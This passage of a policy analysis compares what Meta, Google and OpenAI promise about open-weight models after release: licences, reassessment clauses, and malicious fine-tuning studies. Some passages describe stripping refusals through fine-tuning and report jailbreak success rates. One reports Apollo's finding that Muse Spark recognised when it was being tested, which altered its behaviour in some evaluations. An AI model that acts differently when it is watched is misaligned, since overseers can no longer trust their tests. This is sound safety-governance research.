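By the time Meta opened Muse Spark, it had published much more about the family's risks than version 1.1 required. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before mitigation and "moderate or lower" afterwards. Meta had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and begun monitoring users' long-term behaviour for signs of a threat. It limited its conclusion to deployment within Meta AI, its own assistant.

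In July Meta gave outside developers access through an API, which let them connect the model to their own tools and software. Such a change can call for an updated report under version 2. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has the same date as the launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and focuses on the API because it gave users the most options. This is about as clear an example of Meta following the clause as an outsider could expect to see. Meta also published a narrower report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents.

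Unlike in April, Meta could not rule out in its July assessment that the model was high risk for cyberattacks before mitigation. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%. It remained weak on a harder test, CyScenarioBench, where it scored 0.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26%. As in April, Meta judged the risk moderate or lower once its mitigations were in place.

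Meta describes those mitigations as "tailored to the API deployment context". They include refusals, ways to deter persistent misuse, and ways to assess patterns in a user's activity over time. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusals. The July report defines the high-risk threshold by what the model could do without mitigations, so publishing the weights would not change that rating. But Meta would have to reassess the residual risk, because several of the mitigations would be gone.

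Judging by the July figures, the refusals themselves seem fairly strong. In April, Meta tested the deployed system with all its safeguards, and it refused 98% of the time on BioTIER, the test of biological weapons information. In July, Meta reported 97.7% for the configuration it calls "Muse Spark 1.1", which has refusal training but no filters or other guardrails. That is well above the 80% in the sample standard in version 2. If the open model does as well, it could pass that part of the standard without safeguards running on Meta's servers.

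It could still be easy to misuse after fine-tuning, though. Meta's July tests give a better idea of that danger because they included "Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful", a variant without refusal training that Meta used to estimate an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded copy ends up with something similar, and can then train it on specialist material as well.

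### Muse Glimmer and the edge of the definition

Muse Glimmer was the first Muse model that people could download. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse by training it to imitate the larger model.

The model almost certainly does not meet the computation test for Frontier AI in version 2. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, a model of this size would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, while developers typically report using tens of trillions.

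The capability test is less clear-cut because it also covers models comparable to one that Meta has already found dangerous without mitigations. Meta found this of Muse Spark, so a close enough imitation of Muse Spark would qualify. The scores listed on Hugging Face make it look unlikely that Glimmer qualifies, but they don't settle the question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Glimmer scored 83.5%, slightly below Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 at 85.7%. The two safety tests listed cover leaks of personal information and malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, but not help with weapons.

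If Glimmer falls outside the definition, Meta did not have to publish a preparedness report on it and has none to update after an incident. The promise to test a model with further training before releasing its weights does not apply either, nor do the risk levels and their mitigations. Meta's general incident programme might still apply, but the framework is vague about its scope.

Meta could reasonably infer Glimmer's risk from tests of the larger Muse Spark, since a distilled model rarely outperforms its teacher on dangerous tasks. But only the rating before mitigation can safely carry over, because Muse Spark's moderate rating depended partly on Meta monitoring what users did, which Meta cannot do with Glimmer.

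The small model is also much easier to alter. According to Hugging Face, fine-tuning it takes one 80-gigabyte H100 processor with a lightweight method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, or eight for full fine-tuning. People rent such machines by the hour. Versions under other names are already public. A Hugging Face user posted one called *Optime 30B*, and its page still carries Meta's model card for Glimmer. Tse and colleagues recommend searching for modified models of this kind, but version 2 contains no promise to do so. If Chae and colleagues are right about Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence, Meta also can't easily forbid particular uses of the model.

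Opening Glimmer was not necessarily a mistake, since a model with ordinary scores for its size probably adds little to what attackers can already download. But Meta made almost no promises about Glimmer, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether it kept them.

### Opening Muse Spark

Muse Spark Open differs because Meta says it applied its framework to the model. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Lambert (2026) concludes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. When Glimmer came out, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company was preparing to openly release version 1.2. The file name of the picture on Meta's launch post also contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

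This should be a covered model under the definition in version 2. Version 1.2 followed the model that Meta rated in July as high risk before mitigation, and a successor is unlikely to be less advanced in every risk area. Version 2 also gives the move from hosted access to downloadable weights as an example of a reason to update a report.

On launch day Meta published its detailed results in a model card and wrote that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The card is a public record and was published on time, but by Meta's own description it is not the full report. Meta had time to prepare one, since Wang announced the plan in August and more than nine weeks passed between the releases of Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

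Version 2 sets no time limit for "promptly", but Meta's earlier reports provide a comparison. The July report came out with the model, and the April report is dated twenty days after the launch. A full report dated after 4 November, twenty days from 15 October, would be slow by the standard of those reports, although Meta could still argue that it had been prompt.

Meta justifies the release by saying that the open model received additional safety training and met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. In the part of the model card that Lambert quotes, Meta says the training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", and recommends that people who deploy it add their own guardrails.

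The safety training addresses the right problem, since the open model runs without Meta's monitoring. In Meta's July report, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) succeeded 0.5% of the time on one test, compared with 25.2% for the original Muse Spark. If the open version improved on that, getting dangerous help from it may be quite hard.

Casper and colleagues gave a discouraging estimate of how well defences of this kind withstand fine-tuning, and Meta does not say in its launch post that its new training withstands it any better. Meta also advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a user who wants to avoid guardrails doesn't need a hosting company.

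In Version 2, Meta promises to test this situation by training the model further before it publishes the weights. OpenAI published a study of this kind for its gpt-oss models. Meta's launch post mentions the extra safety training but not this test, so a result, if published, is probably in the model card or the full report. A high refusal rate could not replace that result.

In April, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them concerning dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. That is fairly reassuring, but by July the model's score on a test of situational awareness, or how well it understands its own circumstances, had risen from 29.3 to 55.1. This is more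 worrying for a developer that relies on test results to justify an irreversible release than for one that can correct a hosted model.

### Did the risk fall, or did the comparison change?

A better argument for the release is that people could already download at least one model that was about as useful to an attacker, on Meta's tests, as Muse Spark, which Meta was keeping closed. In April Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the difficult steps towards building a weapon. Muse Spark scored 50% on the biological steps, while the best of the three scored 56.3%. On carrying out the operation, the two tied at 92%. Muse Spark did better on the chemical steps, at 66.7% to 53.3%.

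The field had advanced further by October. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 (released in August) and Kimi K3 (released in July). He compares general ability, and a model can be good at programming without being much help with pathogens. But if an attacker can get a stronger model elsewhere, Meta's release probably adds less risk than its rating before mitigation suggests.

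Meta did not make this argument in its launch post. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave a different explanation: Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Muse Wonder had just replaced Muse Spark as Meta's most advanced model, so Wang's explanation implies that a model becomes suitable for release partly because Meta has built a better one.

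That is not the framework's rule, though it may make business sense and often coincides with safety, since older models tend to have more open rivals. A model that could substantially contribute to a biological attack in July can still do so in October, even if its maker has launched a stronger one. An updated report would need to show either that the new safeguards were good enough for downloaded copies or that the model added little to existing risks, and the two claims require different evidence.

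Lambert mostly discusses other complaints. Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model, but he estimates that it lowered the model's score on a general capability index by only about one point. He himself criticises the licence, which comes with an acceptable use policy and also covers the model's outputs. He expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. If he is right, Meta's legal power to respond to misuse will do little to discourage ordinary violations.

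### Breach, permitted delay or no verdict

The wording seems to allow Meta to publish the card first and the full report later. A breach of the update clause would be easier to establish if Meta never published the report, or published it without the risk level before mitigation and the evidence for the residual risk, both of which version 2 requires and anyone can check for.

This assumes that the clause was still in force. Meta assessed Muse Spark 1.1 under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in July and Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework in October, so the name changed in between. At least some of the old structure seems to have survived. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for Muse Wonder without safeguards, and rated the remaining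 risk moderate or lower. Those are version 2's risk levels, but their use doesn't show that Meta also kept the duty to update reports. If Meta dropped that duty, even a very late report would not break a promise.

The claim that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds is the hardest to judge. The thresholds depend on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and benchmark scores can't settle that. Outsiders can rerun the tests on the downloaded weights and may find that Meta's numbers were wrong. If the numbers are right and outsiders disagree only about what counts as substantial, they have shown that Meta's judgement is questionable, but not that it broke its commitment.

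Meta followed the same sequence for Muse Wonder, publishing a model card at launch with a fuller report to come. The order matters less for a hosted model, because Meta can still act on any serious mistake that readers of the report spot. With Muse Spark Open, outside experts get the full assessment only after people have started downloading the weights. The update clause permits this because the report is due promptly after circumstances change, and by then Meta may be unable to reverse the change.

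## What does Google promise about Gemma?

Google makes only one promise that directly concerns downloaded copies of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. In the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, Google commits to "monitoring downstream model usage". It does not explain what it will look for, how, or what it will do if it finds something. Most of its other statements about what happens after release either allow Google to act without requiring it to, or concern its more capable closed models.

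There is a lot of Gemma usage to monitor. Google's open source blog post *Gemma 4* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads of the whole family and over 100,000 variants when Gemma 4 launched in spring 2026. By 20 August, downloads had passed one billion, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one automated system may download the same file every day.

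Gemma 4 is still the newest generation. Google added a 12-billion-parameter version on 3 June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). In December it released CellGemma, a Gemma 4 model that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

### The older models have the stricter licence

Google released earlier Gemma models under its own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*. Gemma 4 is the first generation under Apache 2.0, as The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, apply only to the older models listed in an appendix and direct Gemma 4 users to a separate licence. Google still offers the older models for download, so both sets of terms are in use.

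| | Older models: Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Those in Google's Prohibited Use Policy, and anything illegal | The licence lists none |
| Restricting use | Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaches the terms | No such power |
| Ending the licence | Google may terminate it for any breach, and the user must then delete all copies | The copyright licence is irrevocable; the patent licence ends for users who sue over patents |
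| Passing the model on | The next user must accept the same use restrictions | The next user must get the licence and notices, but no use restrictions |
| Updates | Google may update the model | No provision |

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, in a copy dated 21 February 2024, bans uses such as violating other people's rights and facilitating dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. Google reserves the right to update the policy, so it could ban a misuse of Gemma 3 discovered after release without changing the model. However, a court might not enforce the new ban against someone who downloaded the weights earlier and never saw it, given the doubts that Chae and colleagues raise about such terms. Google can't add bans through the licence for Gemma 4.

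Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, presents the licence change as a response to feedback from developers, whom the company says it believes in supporting "without restrictive barriers". The change has the odd result that Google can end the licence of someone who misuses Gemma 3 but not of someone who misuses Gemma 4, the stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% and the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3%, though Google tested only the newer one in a mode that lets it reason before answering.

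### What "remotely or otherwise" could mean

In section 3.2 of the older terms, Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise". The phrase also appears in a copy of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* from April 2024 and in the version that Google had online on 17 October 2025.

When Google hosts Gemma itself, it can easily act on the clause by refusing requests, closing an account or withdrawing the model. It hardly needs the Gemma terms for this, because other terms cover its servers. When a user asked on Google's developer forum what they could build with Gemma 4 (Dawid_M, in *GEMMA API. Important question*), a reply apparently from Google staff distinguished between using the API and downloading the weights. API users have to follow Google's terms for APIs and generative AI, along with a use policy. Google uses automated systems and human review to detect suspected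 misuse of its generative AI products, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, and it can presumably do the same for Gemma when it runs the model itself.

Google could remotely restrict a downloaded copy of Gemma only if the user chose to run it in software that takes instructions from Google.

"Otherwise" is the more useful half of the phrase, since Google could send a legal demand, terminate the licence and require deletion, or sue in the courts of Santa Clara County, California, which the terms name for disputes. The terms count offering Gemma over the internet as distribution, so they also cover other companies that host the older models. Google can identify these companies, and they can see what their customers ask. One of them might well cut off an abusive customer if Google wrote to it. A letter would do little about a private copy held by someone Google cannot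 identify.

When Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, it gave up little control over determined attackers, because it never had much. It gave up more control over businesses, which have reason to care whether their licence is valid, though the law or the platforms they use may still limit what they do.

None of the older powers obliges Google to act. Google "may" terminate and "may" update, and under section 4.9 it keeps its rights even if it delays using them, so it cannot break these clauses by ignoring misuse. It also does not promise to publish how often it restricts users or ends licences. Google's *Terms of Use archive* links to earlier versions of the terms, so outsiders can follow changes in its powers but cannot see there how Google used them.

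### What Google will do and what it asks of developers

In the safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google commits to monitoring downstream usage but names no methods for doing so. It also encourages developers to monitor their own systems continuously for bias, using evaluation metrics and human review.

Google could keep its promise to monitor Gemma's usage in several ways. It could search for modified versions built to remove refusals, or study misuse of Gemma on its own API for hints about what people do with downloaded copies, as Tse and colleagues suggest. But because Google promises to monitor "usage" rather than misuse, counting downloads and collecting examples of what developers have built would arguably be enough. Google already counts downloads, as its celebration of a billion of them shows.

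Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, omits the promise to monitor downstream usage. In the card, Google says it provides "reporting mechanisms for users to flag misuse", but it does not identify them there or promise to read or answer the reports. Meta, by contrast, gave Llama 4 users a dedicated email address. Gemma 4's licence lists no forbidden uses, so a reported misuse may not breach it. Google would then have no grounds to terminate the licence, even if it agreed with the complaint.

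The rest of the advice in the two documents encourages developers to add content safeguards suited to their products and to follow privacy rules. This is sensible because developers, not Google, control the apps they build on Gemma, but it does nothing about people who download the model to misuse it.

Neither document contains a reassessment clause. The closest the report comes is saying that the benefits of openness "must be continuously evaluated" against the risk of malicious use. Google does not say who will do this or when, and the sentence is about openness in general, so it doesn't require anyone to test Gemma 4 again.

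A second test would also be hard to compare with the first because Google gives no violation rates. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety and "minimal policy violations". Google ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for a model that people will run without them. It does not report testing a maliciously fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, so readers cannot tell how the model behaves once someone has trained it not to refuse.

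Google also does not mention that it cannot take the weights back. The safety paragraph on its product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, covers infrastructure security but not the period after release. The company writes far more about its closed models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, is more than ninety pages long and has a section called "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement". Part of this difference is unavoidable, because Google can enforce rules against Gemini accounts. But the Gemini report also covers tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Google could publish such tests for an open model just as easily.

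In the technical report, Google promises to share later Gemma models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". Google has full control over this decision, and applying the rule sincerely could prevent a dangerous release. But the test is Google's own confidence, and Google does not promise to publish its reasoning, so the public record would not show whether it had reviewed a model carefully before releasing it.

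### Is Gemma a frontier model?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains more detailed commitments. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest in late September, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The framework applies to frontier models, which Google defines partly as models whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models".

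Gemma 4 is very unlikely to be a covered model. Taken literally, the definition might include it, because it easily exceeds Gemma 3, but Google surely means its leading models. On its safety page, Google DeepMind uses the term for its "most powerful foundation models", and the largest Gemma 4 model is small enough to run on a workstation.

Google writes in the technical report that its testing of Gemma 4 involved "upholding the commitments laid out in our Frontier Safety Framework". This is puzzling, because if the framework does not cover Gemma, Google could uphold it without doing anything for Gemma. The report also cites the 2024 announcement of the framework, although three newer versions had appeared by the time the report came out. The citation may simply be out of date, but it makes it unclear which commitments Google means.

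Google could have settled the matter by publishing the result of a check described in version 3.1. Under that version, Google "may" examine non-frontier models to see whether they need a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. The check uses a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. Google does not promise to run it on every Gemma release or to announce the result.

The optional check matters because Google defines a frontier model relative to its best models, so a Gemma model could have a dangerous capability and still not count as one. For example, a future Gemini model might give serious help with biological weapons, and a Gemma model might do the same two years later, when Gemini is so far ahead that Gemma still isn't a frontier model. Google would then be relying on its staff to choose to run the check. Meta's version 2 covers this case because it also applies to models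 at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous.

The assessment of the Gemini model would not necessarily apply to Gemma either. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A smaller model trained separately would normally count as a different model, even if Google built it with the same technology.

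### What the framework would ask of an open release

If a Gemma model fell under the framework, Google would measure it against two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is the point at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A tracked capability level, new in version 3.1, is the equivalent point for significant but less than severe harm.

Before releasing a model that reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge that its mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It also recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights. Publishing the weights makes that security pointless, so Google allows itself to decide instead that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It gives no method for weighing them and does not promise to publish the decision.

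The requirement on residual risk still applies, and it should be difficult to meet. Google's examples of mitigations include monitoring, moderating accounts, verifying users and patching jailbreaks, most of which depend on hosting the model. Google also acknowledges in section 2.1.1 that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards trained into the model. But Google may also consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If one is, Google can argue that its release adds little risk. This argument is often reasonable, and it is probably the easiest way for Google to release the weights of a model that has crossed a threshold.

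Google's commitments become much weaker after deployment. It lists incidents in the framework's risk areas after the word "including", which makes them a required part of post-market monitoring under the drafting convention that Zhu follows. But Google writes that what it learns from this monitoring "may" lead it to revise its risk assessments and mitigations, so the clause does not require any revision. If Google makes a material change to a safety case, the change "will" go to an internal governance body for review, but Google does not have to tell the public.

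Google makes one firmer commitment to reassessment. If a model shows enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments", though it does not say how often. This clause concerns models acting against their operators, and the safeguards in it are for Google's internal use of such models. It does not address attackers' use of downloaded weights.

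The table gives the answers to the six questions for these commitments and for the licence power. "Partly" under the first question means Google names itself or an unspecified internal body.

| Clause | Who acts? | What do they watch or test? | What is the trigger? | What action follows? | By when? | What public trace? | Reaches downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring downstream usage (technical report, July 2026) | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes |
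| Reporting mechanisms (Gemma 4 model card) | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Yes |
| Weighing benefits before release (technical report) | Partly | Partly | Specified | Partly | Specified | Absent | Future models only |
| Restricting use (Gemma terms, April 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Older models, mainly through hosts |
| Updates after deployment (framework 3.1) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Only if covered |
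| Periodic reassessment (framework 3.1) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Only if covered |
| Warning governments (framework 3.1) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Only if covered |
| Yearly framework review (framework 3.1) | Partly | Specified | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Indirectly |

Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments, but only if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Even then, it does not promise to tell governments or the people who have downloaded the model.

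The yearly review has the clearest deadline, 17 April 2027. But Google promises only to review its framework, while Meta promises to update its own, so Google can keep its promise without publishing anything if it decides that no changes are needed. The review must also assess whether Google followed the framework, but the findings go to unnamed corporate bodies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new thresholds but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability. Google has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the framework itself gives outsiders no way to see the review's results.

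### The withdrawal from AI Studio

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after a US senator complained about the model. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model made up a story and gave links to fake news articles. Google announced the removal late on Friday 31 October 2025, within hours of her publishing the letter, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

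Google said it had not intended Gemma for consumers' factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers through its API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). People could also still download the weights. In a second letter, on 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that the removal had not contained the problem because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, according to her office's summary, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

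She was right about the downloaded copies. But Google also kept the model running on its own servers for API users, where it could have withdrawn or filtered the model, so it partly chose to limit its response. That choice fits Google's explanation that the wrong people were using Gemma, since developers should know that a small model invents facts. It does less to protect someone the model defames in an application a developer has built for the public.

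No clause clearly governed Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio. Section 3.2 of the Gemma terms, which was already in force, lets Google restrict use that it believes breaches the agreement. Google could have argued that prompting a defamatory answer broke the use policy's ban on content that violates a person's rights. But it removed Gemma for everyone on AI Studio, including people who had broken no rule. Google did not need a clause to do this, because it can decide which models to offer on its own website.

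The framework, then at version 3.0, did not apply either. It concerns severe risks and does not cover a false allegation against one person, however much it harms that person. No Gemma document required Google to investigate the complaint, correct the model or warn people who had downloaded it. Google therefore broke no promise by leaving the weights available, and it withdrew the model from AI Studio without having promised to do so.

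Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, given the same question, did not invent an allegation. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had chosen not to. The comparison suggests that a better result was possible, but Gemini is a larger product that Google hosts, and some of its safeguards may be outside the model and so missing from a download. Google could still change how it trained the next Gemma. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes using examples that encourage the model to hedge or refuse in order to reduce fabrications. It doesn't mention the incident, so readers cannot tell whether the complaint influenced the training.

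If Gemma 4 produced a similar falsehood today, Google could again remove the model from its own services within hours. But it would have less power over other companies' services than it had in 2025, because it could no longer threaten to end their licence to use the model.

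## What does OpenAI promise about gpt-oss?

OpenAI makes few promises about gpt-oss after release. The reason it gives in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (5 August 2025) is that attackers could fine-tune the models to cause harm, and OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor "revoke access". Google and Meta state this limit less directly in their own documents.

Most of what OpenAI has published about the safety of gpt-oss concerns tests it ran before releasing the weights, because it could not correct a mistake afterwards. The tests are unusually thorough, but OpenAI has not committed to running them again.

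OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the two models in the release as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes.

### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI judged the models against version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. Under the framework, the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.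 As released, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the indicative thresholds for High in any of the three areas.

However, an attacker would modify the released model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore tried to modify it as a capable attacker might, using the company's own training methods. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desired answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

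OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version further for biology, using specialist data and web search practice, and another for cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. It did not train a version for AI research because it considered the model far from the High capability threshold in that area and doubted that fine-tuning would change this.

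The comparison model was o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines the main results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Standard of comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts; the released model scored 0% because it refused |
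| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | Experts' most common answers: 80%; expert at the 80th percentile: 63% | Between the two, and one point above o3 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | Experts: 54% or 42%, depending on the measure | Below both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Expert at the 80th percentile: 36.4% | Below |
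| Professional-level hacking exercises | o3 | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Professionals should be able to solve all of them | 0% without hints |

In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model on average did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

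The refusals contribute little to this conclusion. Once Wallace and colleagues removed them, the model went from answering none of the questions to outperforming experts (first row of the table). OpenAI's case for release therefore depends on what the model cannot do, mainly its trouble correcting laboratory errors. That is a better basis for an open release than a refusal rate, which Meta uses in its sample standard for biology, because an attacker has to add a missing ability rather than just remove a safeguard.

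### How long does the result hold?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their specialist training sets were small, the agent software that connected the model to tools was fairly simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the model's failures in hacking exercises came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches. Better agent software can compensate for some of these weaknesses without changing the weights, and such software has improved considerably since August 2025.

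However, in cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None of their extra methods added more than four percentage points. Small improvements in technique would therefore probably not change the result much, though this is weaker evidence about the effect of a much better method or a much larger set of specialist data.

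OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during testing. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The case for that conclusion has almost certainly grown stronger since, because by autumn 2026 people could also download Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Muse Spark Open, and an attacker would have little reason to prefer gpt-oss.

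The best argument against repeating the study on gpt-oss is that the same effort might reveal more about a newer model. But Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying only on comparisons between open models, because a series of releases could bring open models to High capability without any single release making a clear jump. Repeating the study would also show whether the 2025 method underestimated gpt-oss, which would help anyone planning to use that method for another release.

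Neither the paper nor the model card contains a promise to repeat the tests. In June 2026, the model card on OpenAI's safety site still had only its original date, which suggests the company had not updated it.

### What the reviewers could ask for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method before release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. It added training data on laboratory errors, wrote a new test that models could not have seen online, updated a virology test, and stated its assumptions about attackers more clearly. It also reported refusals separately from other failures.

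In the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted it to use software that picks the best of several attempts in all its tests. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- They wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal.
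- They wanted it to estimate how much an open model could help by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered almost all of its harmless substitute questions.

The card does not list the other eight recommendations that OpenAI rejected, so readers cannot tell whether any concerned the period after release.

METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account on 23 October. By its count, OpenAI fully implemented eight of the 17, including five of the six urgent ones. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that these conditions did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

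The rules of the review largely excluded questions about what happens after release. According to METR, recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. A proposal to retest the model after a year would not have qualified. METR was also not asked to consider what might happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and published the new weights. Even without harmful intent, the start-up might give attackers a much better starting point than the model OpenAI tested.

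Only one item on the card's list clearly concerns the period after release. Reviewers had asked OpenAI to define what attackers with few resources could do. OpenAI clarified the text but left estimates of the attackers' costs "flagged for follow-up". These estimates matter because an attack that costs a million dollars one year may be much cheaper a few years later. OpenAI did not say who would produce the estimates, when, or whether it would publish them.

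METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Anyone with enough money and expertise can repeat the fine-tuning on the public weights, and might find that the model now beats experts on ProtocolQA. METR thinks that test is especially important because o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on the other three biology tests METR considered. But without the thresholds, an outsider could show only that the model was more capable than OpenAI had measured, and OpenAI could still maintain that the model was below High.

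### Can the framework reach weights already published?

The *Preparedness Framework* sets fairly demanding requirements before a release. Section 3.2 gives releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of an existing model. Section 3.1 gives fine-tuning as the example of how to adapt tests when the weights will be public, and the study of gpt-oss follows this approach.

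However, the framework applies to new or updated deployments, and a copy of gpt-oss that someone else has modified is not a deployment by OpenAI. Three clauses might still lead the company to reassess the model.

In the most relevant one, OpenAI first admits that any single test of a model's capabilities is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It then writes that it monitors new techniques for drawing out capabilities and will "reassess our evaluations as needed". This could mean retesting old models with new techniques, but the more natural reading is that OpenAI will improve the tests for its next model, because the section is about how to design evaluations. Under either reading, OpenAI decides what reassessment is needed.

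Section 4.2 is firmer. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it "will" check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This reassessment clause is useful for a hosted model but fits gpt-oss badly, because OpenAI said on release day that it expected attackers to be able to remove the refusals. Thousands of copies without refusals would be consistent with that expectation. Evidence that the model is more capable than OpenAI thought would undermine the release decision, but it would not show that the safeguards had failed.

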